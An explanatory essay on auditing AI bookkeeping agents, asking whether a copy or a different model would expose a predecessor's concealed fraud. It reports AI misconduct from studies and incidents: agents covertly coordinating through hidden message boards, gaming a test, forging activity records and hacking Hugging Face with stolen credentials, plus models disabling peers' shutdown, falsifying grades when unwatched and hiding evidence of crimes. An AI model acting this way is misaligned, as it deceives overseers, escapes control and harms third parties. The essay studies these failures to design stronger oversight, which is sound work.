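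The OCC's framework could also help a bank decide which agents to suspend. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of the OCC's examples, in which a simple agent that can initiate transactions might pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The Federal Reserve identifies sensitive posts in much the same way.

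Other proposals would have people check agents while the agents keep working. A European Banking Authority official said in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that the authority wants human checks at many points in a chain of AI processes. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argues for adapting the controls firms use for employees. It recommends approval steps, restricted access, periodic tests under realistic and hostile conditions, and suspending or retiring an agent that exceeds its authority.

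After experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into other organisations' systems, several US banks tightened control of their internal agents on their own initiative. An unnamed source told the Hindustan Times that banks were limiting how long agents can keep working and making backup plans in case they have to shut one down. A time limit alone does not make an agent absent if its next session loads the same notes, uses the same credentials and takes back the same accounts.

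## Does a new instance of the same model expose what its predecessor hid?

A new instance of the same model will often expose a lapping scheme by accident, because it posts payments to the right accounts and misses the deadlines for the entries that kept the scheme hidden. It is less reliable at recognising and reporting the scheme. It may leave a false entry hidden because it shares the inclination that led the first instance to hide it, and adding more copies does little to fix that.

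### The argument against a copy

The argument runs as follows:

1. To expose a scheme, a stand-in has to notice something wrong and report it.
2. Instances of one model share the same dispositions.
3. The first instance hid something, so it was disposed to conceal.
4. The second instance is therefore probably disposed to conceal as well, and the firm can't rely on it to report.

The first premise leaves out the customers. Birch & Sons gets a reminder for a bill it has already paid, whether or not the stand-in is honest. Even if the rest of the argument is sound, it casts doubt only on whether the stand-in would expose what its predecessor hid, and customers still could.

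The second premise is partly true. A model's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so two instances with identical instructions may act differently. In the coffee simulation, the same pair of models traded at inflated prices in some runs but not in others, and a one-sentence warning stopped these trades.

But a new instance usually inherits much of its predecessor's context along with its weights. If the wholesaler's agent hid the gaps because a manager had told it never to leave a difference unexplained, a new instance given the same instruction is under the same pressure. Changing the instruction may do more good than replacing the agent.

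The third premise infers a general tendency from one act. A model that normally reports irregularities may still have hidden something because of a muddled context or a dishonest manager. How much the discovery should lower the firm's confidence in the model depends on how much more likely a model that tends to conceal things would have been to hide it than one that normally reports.

Suppose the wholesaler starts out 90% confident that its model is the kind that reports irregularities. Suppose also that a concealing model is 21 times as likely as a reporting one to leave a hidden false entry. Once such an entry exists, the probability that the model is the reporting kind is

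0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21) = 0.3.

If the manager ordered the false postings, a reporting model might well have obeyed too. With a ratio of 3 instead of 21, the probability is 0.75. So the strength of the third premise depends on where the fault came from.

When the wholesaler schedules a routine absence, it doesn't know whether there is anything to find. It should still plan around the lower figure, because the stand-in's willingness to report matters only if there is something to report.

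### A successor that breaks the scheme by accident

Suppose the wholesaler suspends its posting agent while fifty gaps are open, then starts a new instance of the same model without the old agent's notes. The new instance has no record of the gaps. Like an honest human stand-in, it credits each payment to the customer who sent it, so the gaps that the old agent would have covered with that money stay open.

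If each wrong reminder again has a one in five chance of prompting a customer to call, the chance of at least one call is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, after the first evening's five reminders, and about 89% after the second evening. These chances are the same whether or not the model is inclined to report anything.

Whether customers' complaints expose the scheme depends on who receives them. If the new instance also handles customers' queries, Birch's complaint goes to the same model whose honesty is in doubt. The wholesaler can avoid this by sending complaints to a person who has no part in posting payments. Switching to a copy of the model can then work well as a control against lapping, even if the copy would never have reported the scheme itself.

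The same ignorance helps schemes that need little upkeep to continue. An honest successor will unknowingly continue the fraud by paying a fictitious supplier that the old agent put on the approved list, or by applying payment-matching rules that the old agent changed. It will expose a scheme by accident only when the scheme needs new false entries, which an uninformed successor has no reason to make.

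### How a copy could keep the scheme going

A successor doesn't need its predecessor's notes to discover a lapping scheme. The remittance advices show who paid, and the ledger shows whose account was credited. By comparing the two, the successor can list all fifty gaps and their deadlines. The firm can't withhold these records, because the successor needs them to do the work.

Depending on its disposition, the instance might use the list to report the gaps or to start covering them. It might also continue the scheme without recognizing it as one. For months, incoming payments have cleared the oldest debts on other customers' accounts, so an instance told to follow existing practice could take this for the firm's convention.

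The time a successor needs to work out the pattern gives the wholesaler some protection. If it takes three days, 15 reminders will already have gone out, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one customer will have called. But an agent can compare a few weeks of payments quickly, and if it does so on the first morning, it could cover that day's five gaps before any reminder goes out.

A copy could also start lapping independently, with a single posting. Suppose the new instance has orders to settle every complaint on the day it arrives and never to refer one to a person. Birch calls and proves that it paid. The instance can't find Birch's $1,000, because the old agent used it to clear Alder's account, but $1,000 has just come in from Dale Roofing. If the instance credits that money to Birch, it settles the complaint, but Dale now appears to owe $1,000.

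Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, though the agents were cheating on a test rather than keeping books. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and some discovered that they could leave messages there in the names of folders they created. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members of METR, an AI safety research organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

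Erasing the agents' messages did not stop them from communicating. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI found agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new copy of the store with an empty cache, which erased the old messages. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents in new runs were exchanging messages again by a different method. Late that evening another agent, unaware of their message board, built a second one, which became the main board. METR doesn't identify the models behind the earlier boards, so this isn't clean evidence that one set of weights keeps producing the same scheme. Many of the agents also had an impossible task, and all could reach the same store. A firm that replaces an agent but keeps its orders and tools leaves those conditions in place.

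The same investigation describes one agent taking over from another. About ten hours after the main board appeared, its founder received a message from an agent with the same task and much more of its computing budget left, asking for the founder's notes. This second agent was probably an instance of the same model, because about 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on one experimental OpenAI model. The founder posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects, including its research into cheating. The second agent accepted the founder's claim in the file that it had already inspected a piece of source code, and decided not to check the code again. The second agent then became one of the board's main organisers and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, mostly aimed at making a cheat look legitimate.

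The founder chose to hand over its work, whereas the wholesaler would withhold the notes. But a copy may need only short traces. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too brief to make sense without more context, and suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, a copy may be more likely than any other reader to understand a cryptic reference that the old agent left in a ledger entry.

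### Why more copies add so little

Copies of a model are easy to make, so a firm might hope to make up for one unreliable stand-in by using several, one after another. This works well with people whose decisions to report are independent, but with copies of the same model, adding more raises the chance that at least one will report only up to a limit.

Let d be the probability that a stand-in notices the problem, and r the probability that it reports what it notices. If k stand-ins are independent, the probability that at least one of them exposes the scheme is

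1 − (1 − d × r)ᵏ.

Now suppose that copies share a fixed disposition. Either all of them report what they notice or none does, and r is the probability that the model is the reporting kind. The probability becomes

r × (1 − (1 − d)ᵏ),

which can never exceed r. The table takes d as 0.8. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for bookkeeping agents.

| Stand-ins | Probability of reporting (r) | One stand-in exposes the scheme | At least one of five does |
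|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 72% | 99.8% |
| Copies with a shared disposition | 0.9 | 72% | 90% |
| Independent | 0.3 | 24% | 75% |
| Copies with a shared disposition | 0.3 | 24% | 30% |

For a firm with a scheme to uncover, the most important comparison is between the first and last rows. Five independent people almost certainly expose the scheme, while five copies of a suspect model do so less than a third of the time. Even twenty copies would expose it only 30% of the time, and one independent person, at 72%, is more effective than any number of copies.

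The loss has two causes, which the middle rows separate. One is the lower chance of reporting, which would make independent stand-ins worse as well. The other is sharing, which lowers the chance of exposure with five stand-ins from 75% to 30%. Sharing does less harm when the model is probably honest, because five copies with r at 0.9 still reach 90%.

These calculations favor copies by assuming that each has an independent chance of noticing. If all of them overlook the same kind of false entry, additional copies add nothing to the first, and five copies expose the scheme 24% of the time.

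In another respect, the figures are too pessimistic, because dispositions are seldom fixed. If a change of wording or task makes a copy decide afresh whether to report, the copies' decisions become more like those of separate people. If those decisions were fully independent, five copies with r at 0.3 would reach the 75% in the third row. A firm that uses several copies should therefore give them different jobs, since copies with the same instructions will mostly repeat each other's decisions. It might ask one to post payments, another to explain every complaint and a third to list payments credited to the wrong customer.

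### Do models go easier on their own work?

A fresh instance has one real advantage over the instance it replaces: it hasn't just made the entries it is reviewing. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by testing ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including open versions, on tasks such as writing a software fix and rating whether it was correct. In one arrangement, the model rated a fix it had just written in the same conversation. In another, a fresh instance rated the same fix, which was presented as coming from a user.

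Each fix came with tests, so the researchers knew which ones worked. In a fresh context, the model rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a fix from its own previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The bias raised scores most for faulty fixes, where a check was most useful.

In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes sent confidential documents to outsiders. It rated the risk of this action at 9 or 10 out of 10 when shown it in a fresh context, but sometimes at 0 in the conversation where it had sent the documents. Reversals in which the original conversation produced the higher rating were five to ten times rarer. In one test, a code change followed a malicious instruction planted in a file, and the bias made a model five times as likely to approve it. Giving models longer to reason did not consistently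 reduce the bias.

This finding partly supports replacement. A new instance that receives the ledger as material to check is in the same position as the fresh reviewer, even though its weights are the same as the old agent's. The firm loses this advantage if its software loads the old agent's conversation as though the new instance had written it. But telling a model that it had written the fix did not by itself produce the bias, so the wholesaler doesn't need to hide that a copy made the entries to avoid this bias.

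The experiment measures how well a model judges an action when asked to. A stand-in that is posting payments isn't asked, so it has to decide for itself that an old entry is worth a second look. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier. In addition, a fix to a program is easier to check than an entry whose truth depends on a missing document.

Earlier studies had found a different kind of favouritism, in which a model prefers its own output to others'. As Khullar and colleagues summarise them, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to the preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity, since models gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, as their own text is. Bookkeeping offers less scope for this than essays do. The entry "Birch, $1,000, 16 March" has almost no style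 to recognise. A paragraph explaining why Birch's balance is only a timing difference has a recognisable style, and a copy of the model that wrote it may rate it as more convincing than a person would.

OpenAI's investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse it. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The first instance to review this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

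Only about 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewers were mostly examining a different OpenAI model. They found a good deal when the investigators asked about something specific. An early search for deception missed that the agents had forged their own activity records, but a later search for tampering found this in at least 96 transcripts. The later search still missed some cases, including forgery by the agent that had founded the board. A copy checking its predecessor's work will probably do better with a precise question and the source records than with the predecessor's own account of its reasons.

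### Do models shield one another?

An agent reviewing another agent's entries might judge them leniently by mistake, but it might also choose to protect the agent that made them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect it without being told to. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. The highest rate of this behaviour in any condition was 99%. Models protected a peer more when it had cooperated with them in the past, but some protected it even when they recognised that it had been uncooperative.

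In one of the arrangements, a model had to grade another model's work, which is close to a stand-in's job. Fortune (2026) reports that in some cases the grader appeared to mark accurately when it thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when it thought they weren't. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune. The model had learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it read while doing the task.

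It is less clear why the models did this. A second Fortune article (2026) gives the researchers' tentative explanations. The models may be imitating how people in their training data protect one another. They may also have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity with other AI systems. If the aversion is general, a model might also protect a human bookkeeper, and a copy would be no worse a replacement in this respect than any other model with the same aversion.

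The study is about shutdown. Reporting a false entry doesn't itself shut down the old instance, but it might lead to that, and a model with this information would have a reason not to report the entry. The wholesaler can reduce the risk by telling the new instance nothing about the old one's record or prospects. If the new instance sees only payments, invoices and accounts, it has little information about a peer to protect. Old emails and comments in the ledger may still show that another agent did the work.

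### Who joined in at Hugging Face, and who reported it

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board at OpenAI went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The other 500 or so, about two in five, didn't take part, which might mean that they had scruples.

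According to METR, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. At most about 50 of the 500 agents that stayed out could therefore have come from this group. Most of the others had probably stopped running before the attack or found the board too late to take part. Agents that weren't attacking Hugging Face were often working on another way to cheat. Some built easier versions of the programs they had to break into, and some set alarms to capture information about the scorer. Others looked for the intended solution together, which was also against the rules because OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

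A few agents did object. One worked out that another was uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided to stay out of it. A second refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. In a third case, an agent found a way to use a hacked system to email the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Copies can disagree, and one can restrain another. But according to METR, the agent that objected to the email had probably joined the attack itself. It objected to only one step of a project that it otherwise accepted.

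No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting someone to the hacking or cheating. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to alert anyone. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, about twelve would have done so. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the search and may have missed a case, but the result still looks much more like the product of a shared disposition, or a shared situation, than of 1,200 separate decisions.

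It is hard to tell whether the agents acted alike because they were similar or because they influenced each other, since they could read one another's messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the obedience. The agents on the board were also far from a random sample of the tens of thousands that had started the test. Most had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, so the 90% is not an estimate of how often a fresh bookkeeping agent would join a fraud.

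The lack of an obvious way to report is the easiest of these conditions for a firm to change. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines what models do when they have a way to report. Each model could open or close channels to an AI monitor and to several levels of human staff, and an open channel carried the model's own structured report of its misbehaviour. Under the study's "mandated" and "incentivized" instructions, models sent fewer reports to stricter levels of human staff and almost none to the strictest, the lead level. They sent about as many to the junior level as to the AI monitor, and some models sent more.

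These were reports of a model's own misbehaviour, and a stand-in might be more willing to report a predecessor's. The same paper describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to report their own scheming through a dedicated tool. If such training also made agents more willing to report a predecessor's false entries, every copy of the trained model would share that willingness.

Until someone tests that in an accounts department, the wholesaler shouldn't let the stand-in choose who hears about a problem. An agent that can report a discrepancy to either a junior clerk or the auditors may pick the clerk, who is more likely to accept timing as the explanation for Hart's $4,000. The firm can instead have its system send every customer complaint and every discrepancy the stand-in records directly to the auditors.

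## Does switching to a different model work better?

A different model is usually a better stand-in than a copy, but it isn't independent, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. It is much less clear whether they also share a tendency to hide things, because few researchers have tested it.

Switching could help because the new model may have different blind spots and notice a false entry that the old agent overlooked. Unlike more copies of the old model, it may also have different dispositions and report an entry that the old agent hid. In the coffee simulation, for example, GPT-6 Astra proposed trades at inflated prices and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them.

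### What two models may have in common

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so two models may have picked up the same misconceptions about bookkeeping from the same textbooks. Some developers also train a new model on an older model's answers, mistakes included. Two companies may start from the same base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Most developers then use similar kinds of feedback, in which people or other models score answers and training favours answers with high scores. If the scorers prefer tidy explanations to open questions, several companies' models may learn to explain discrepancies away.

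A buyer can't always see these connections. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, unsurprisingly, since one seems to be based on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

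The new model also takes over its predecessor's setup. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing an agent's whole configuration, including its instructions, memory and tools. A model from another company that receives the old agent's instructions is therefore under the same pressure as a copy of the old model would be.

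### Why separate checkers fail on the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Some wanted separate teams to write the same safety-critical program, so that a computer could run every version and use the majority result. Their reliability estimates assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

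Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. Their test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.

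About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching can't fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

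Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown what follows if that is true. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on case x, which measures how difficult the case is. The average of θ over all cases is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs chosen separately both fail on case x with probability θ(x)², so over all cases

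P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ).

If two models each miss an average fraction p of cases, and their failures are assumed to be independent, both should miss the same case with probability p². The probability of a joint failure is higher than this by the variance in difficulty across cases, where difficulty is the probability that a model misses a given case. The two probabilities are equal only if every case is equally hard.

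The same reasoning applies to two checkers looking for false entries. Suppose 90% of these entries are easy to catch, such as a payment credited to an obviously wrong name, and each checker has a 1% chance of missing each one. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because one payment covers parts of three invoices, and each checker has a 50% chance of missing each one.

| False entries | Share of all | One checker misses | Both miss |
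|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If the two checkers' errors were independent, both would miss the same false entry 0.059², or 0.35%, of the time. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high. A firm that replaces an agent cares most about the entries that agent missed, and most of those are hard. The second checker misses about 43% (2.5/5.9) of the entries the first one missed, although it misses only 5.9% of false entries overall.

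This calculation assumes that the same entries are hard for both checkers. If an entry's difficulty can differ between models A and B, the rate at which both miss it becomes p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), and the covariance can be negative. Suppose 10% of the entries are hard for A and a different 10% are hard for B. Each still misses 5.9%, but both miss only about 0.11%, which is lower than if their misses were independent. Switching models helps to the extent that different entries are hard for the new model.

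AI agents don't seem to differ that much when they write software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with agents from five systems, which used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

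Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues compared the errors of 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer was associated with only two to seven percentage points more agreement, so switching to another company's model may remove little of the overlap. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both are wrong.

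The same underlying problem appears when models estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two runs of one small model, and of 0.59 between runs of different models. If n estimates have errors with correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Thirty estimates from one model are therefore worth 1.10 independent estimates, and thirty from different models are worth 1.65. Switching helps, but most of the error is common to both models. The study could not tell whether models from the same family were more alike than others.

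Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested a switch more directly, using fixed rules to score 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between their failures. Choosing one from another company didn't weaken it significantly further, though this doesn't prove that the company makes no difference. Some of the joint failures may also have come from the handover itself, since poor work from the first agent can cause the second to fail.

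Researchers disagree about whether better models make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models using a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the reverse in programming, where stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. Even so, the least similar pair failed together more often than chance would predict. The trend may depend on the task, so neither result shows what would happen in bookkeeping.

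Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and stayed between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A related model may therefore review the old agent's ledger leniently even if it isn't trying to protect anyone.

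Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide than the company's name to which models share errors. They took 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately. A large difference means that the responses share patterns. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, using a score on which zero means no more agreement than chance. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the responses did not separate the pairs this way. A firm could use such a test to draw up a shortlist of replacement models, but the least similar pairs still shared errors more often than chance.

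A new model can lose whatever independence it has by reading its predecessor's opinions. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that models often gave up their own judgement after seeing a dissenting model's answer and explanation. How far they shifted depended on which models were paired, and small models could overturn the judgements of much larger ones. This is another reason to withhold the old agent's notes, whichever model takes over.

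### Can one model pass a disposition to another?

Shared errors are easier to study than shared dispositions, because researchers can check models' answers against known ones. But one line of research suggests that a disposition can pass from one model to another without anyone reading the training data noticing.

Cloud and colleagues reported the original experiment in 2025. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when both models had the same base model, but did not appear in tests where the base models differed.

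*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces, and only a student with much the same internal structure will turn those changes back into the same preference. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between base models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Different origins may therefore make transfer less likely, but they don't rule it out.

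The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model chose the wolf 50% of the time with the instructions used in its training and 13% of the time with none, compared with 9% before training.

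For a bookkeeping model, the danger would be in training the successor on the old agent's work. A developer might remove every false entry from a year of ledgers, train a new model on the rest, and still pass on some of the old model's inclinations. This is speculation, since a liking for wolves is very different from a habit of hiding debts. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may acquire traits related to the teacher's instead of the same one. A test for lapping alone could therefore miss a more general reluctance to report problems.

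### Would a different model report what the first one hid?

Models differ in whether they will conceal wrongdoing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where they could suppress evidence of a crime to protect a company's profits. Most did so, often stating in their reasoning that they were covering up a crime. Four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, behaved properly throughout. Switching from one of the other twelve to one of these four might have changed the outcome, but switching among the twelve would have offered much less assurance. The four models' good results are hard to interpret, because the scenario resembled one Anthropic had published, and the models may have trained on similar examples or recognised that they were being tested.

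How often agents cheat and how often they admit it can also vary separately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents wrote code to pass a test that conflicted with their specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but their reports to the user varied widely between models. This is some reason to expect that switching models would change what a firm hears about, though these agents were reporting on their own work, not a predecessor's.

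A new model might also be less likely to protect the old one. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treated other AI agents, for instance whether they supported one that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for instances of their own model family than for others. If that concern extended to hiding mistakes, a replacement from another family would be safer, but the study didn't test this. In the earlier shutdown experiments, models protected their peers in different ways. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, which at least alerts the firm, while Gemini 3 Pro often moved the other model to another server.

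### What a switch costs

A different model may be worse at the job, but this matters less for finding old mistakes than for avoiding new ones. Suppose a copy of the old agent misses 5% of false entries in general but 90% of those the old agent missed, while a weaker model misses 15% in general but only 50% of those. If the old agent missed 20 false entries, the copy finds two and the weaker model finds ten. The weaker model will still make more new mistakes while it does the job.

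There is some evidence for this trade. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) asked models to work out from a transcript what a teammate believed. Copies of a Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A team of four different Claude models was less accurate than a team of Opus copies, but in one set of cases its members were all wrong together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the copies. The gain was small, and all four models came from the same company.

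A weaker or less experienced model also raises false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models acting as judges marked down models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong rejects the right answer. A new bookkeeping model may likewise object to a correct entry it doesn't understand, such as one recording Alder's usual single transfer for two invoices.

Even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of work when few entries are false. Suppose the ledger has 10,000 entries, of which 20 are false, and the new model flags half of the false ones and 2% of the good ones. The auditors receive 10 correct flags and about 200 false alarms. If they tire of checking and start to dismiss the new model's reports, the firm loses much of what it gained by switching.

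### Testing a switch with planted irregularities

A firm can measure the overlap between two models by planting known irregularities. It copies the ledger and its source records, adds false entries to the copy, and gives the same material to a fresh instance of each model, with the instructions and tools that model would have in use. The firm works on a copy because a false entry in the live ledger could cause a customer to receive a wrong reminder.

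*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar test for software. It recommends using several types of flaw, some made by the system under test and some by others, along with matched examples without flaws. The wholesaler could plant lapped payments, invented suppliers and unjustified credit memos. It could also order an instance of the old model to hide a shortfall in the test ledger, since that model might hide things in ways people wouldn't think of. Matched entries without flaws would be used to measure false alarms.

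Suppose the wholesaler plants 200 false entries. The old model misses 20, the new model misses 24, and both miss the same 12. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 200 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 2.4, a fifth of the actual number. The new model catches eight of the 20 entries that the old one missed. Whether that justifies a switch depends on how many of those 20 a fresh copy of the old model catches, so the firm should test one too. If the copy catches two, the new model catches six more than the copy does.

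Twenty misses are too few for a precise estimate. The new model missed 60% of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The firm should also calculate the rates for each type of fraud, because two models may miss different fraudulent credit memos but the same invented suppliers. This requires even more planted entries.

No practical number of planted entries can prove that the two models never miss the same one. If at least one model catches each of 300 planted entries, the true joint miss rate could still be 1%, since a test at that rate would show no joint misses about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail. A bookkeeping firm can tolerate more risk than an aircraft designer,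 but it should still treat a clean result as an upper limit on the joint miss rate and not as evidence of independence.

The test has to measure reporting as well as detection. The firm should give the new model its ordinary work, without mentioning errors, and count only the problems that reach the auditors. Afterwards, an auditor can ask the model about each planted entry it didn't report. If the model identifies the fault at once, it could have found it earlier, and the firm needs to look at the model's instructions or disposition. The planted entries should resemble ordinary business, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

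The wholesaler will need new entries whenever it changes either model or its instructions. If it keeps correcting both agents against the same entries, each may improve, but the two may become more alike in what they still miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs that engineers debug together.

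## What does re-performing the work from source records add?

Re-performance can expose a false entry even if no agent would report it and no customer has complained. A fresh instance of the agent posts the same payments again from the source records, and an ordinary program compares the result with the existing ledger. Because the method depends on those records, it misses thefts that left no record and forged records that look genuine.

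### What auditors mean by re-performance

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US-listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines reperformance as "the independent execution of procedures or controls that were originally performed by company personnel". IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard, uses almost the same definition but refers to the organisation's internal control instead of its personnel, which covers an AI agent's work more naturally.

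An auditor might repeat a clerk's bank reconciliation to see whether the result is the same. Re-performance goes further than recalculation, which only checks arithmetic, or inspection, which means examining a document, perhaps for a manager's signature. The lapping clerk's ledger would pass a recalculation because every sum in it is right.

Neither definition specifies whether the auditor may look at the original result first. A firm that re-performs an agent's work should rule this out, since models often defer to another model's answer after seeing it.

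The international standard may soon change. The IAASB, the board that writes it, published proposed revisions on 5 August that include a definition of audit evidence suited to digital records (*Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Comments are due by 15 December. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the final text is unlikely to prescribe how to re-perform an agent's work.

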